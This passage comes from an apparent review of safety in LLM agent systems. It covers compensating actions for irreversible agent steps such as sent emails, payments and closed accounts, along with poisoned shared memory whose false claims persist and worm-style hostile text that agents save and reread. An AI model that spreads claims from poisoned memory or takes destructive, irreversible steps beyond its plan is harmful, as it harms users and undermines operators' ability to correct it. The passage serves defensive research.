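Resetting an agent does not undo an email it has sent or a payment it has made. A benchmark can restore its simulated database before the next attempt, but a bank has to deal with an account that an agent closed by mistake. Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* adapts the Saga pattern from database engineering, which divides a long operation into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed. Compensation can be incomplete, since the airline may keep a fee and a leaked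 password can only be changed. It is safer to check steps that can't be fully reversed before the agent takes them. AgentTether, for instance, allows the least deviation from the plan when an agent is about to do something destructive.

Shared memory can preserve an error after the agent that wrote it is removed. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, cutting links reduced the spread of claims from poisoned memory by an average of 16 points but left the false entries in place. A replacement agent or restarted team that reads the same memory can adopt the same claims. The hostile text in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* similarly persisted in files that agents saved and later reread.

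To clean the memory, an operator must know which entries came from the faulty agent and which later entries relied on them. Xie and colleagues' tracing layer can reconstruct this from old message logs, even if the team ran without the layer. The operator could then delete or recheck the affected entries, as long as the logs also show what each agent wrote to memory.
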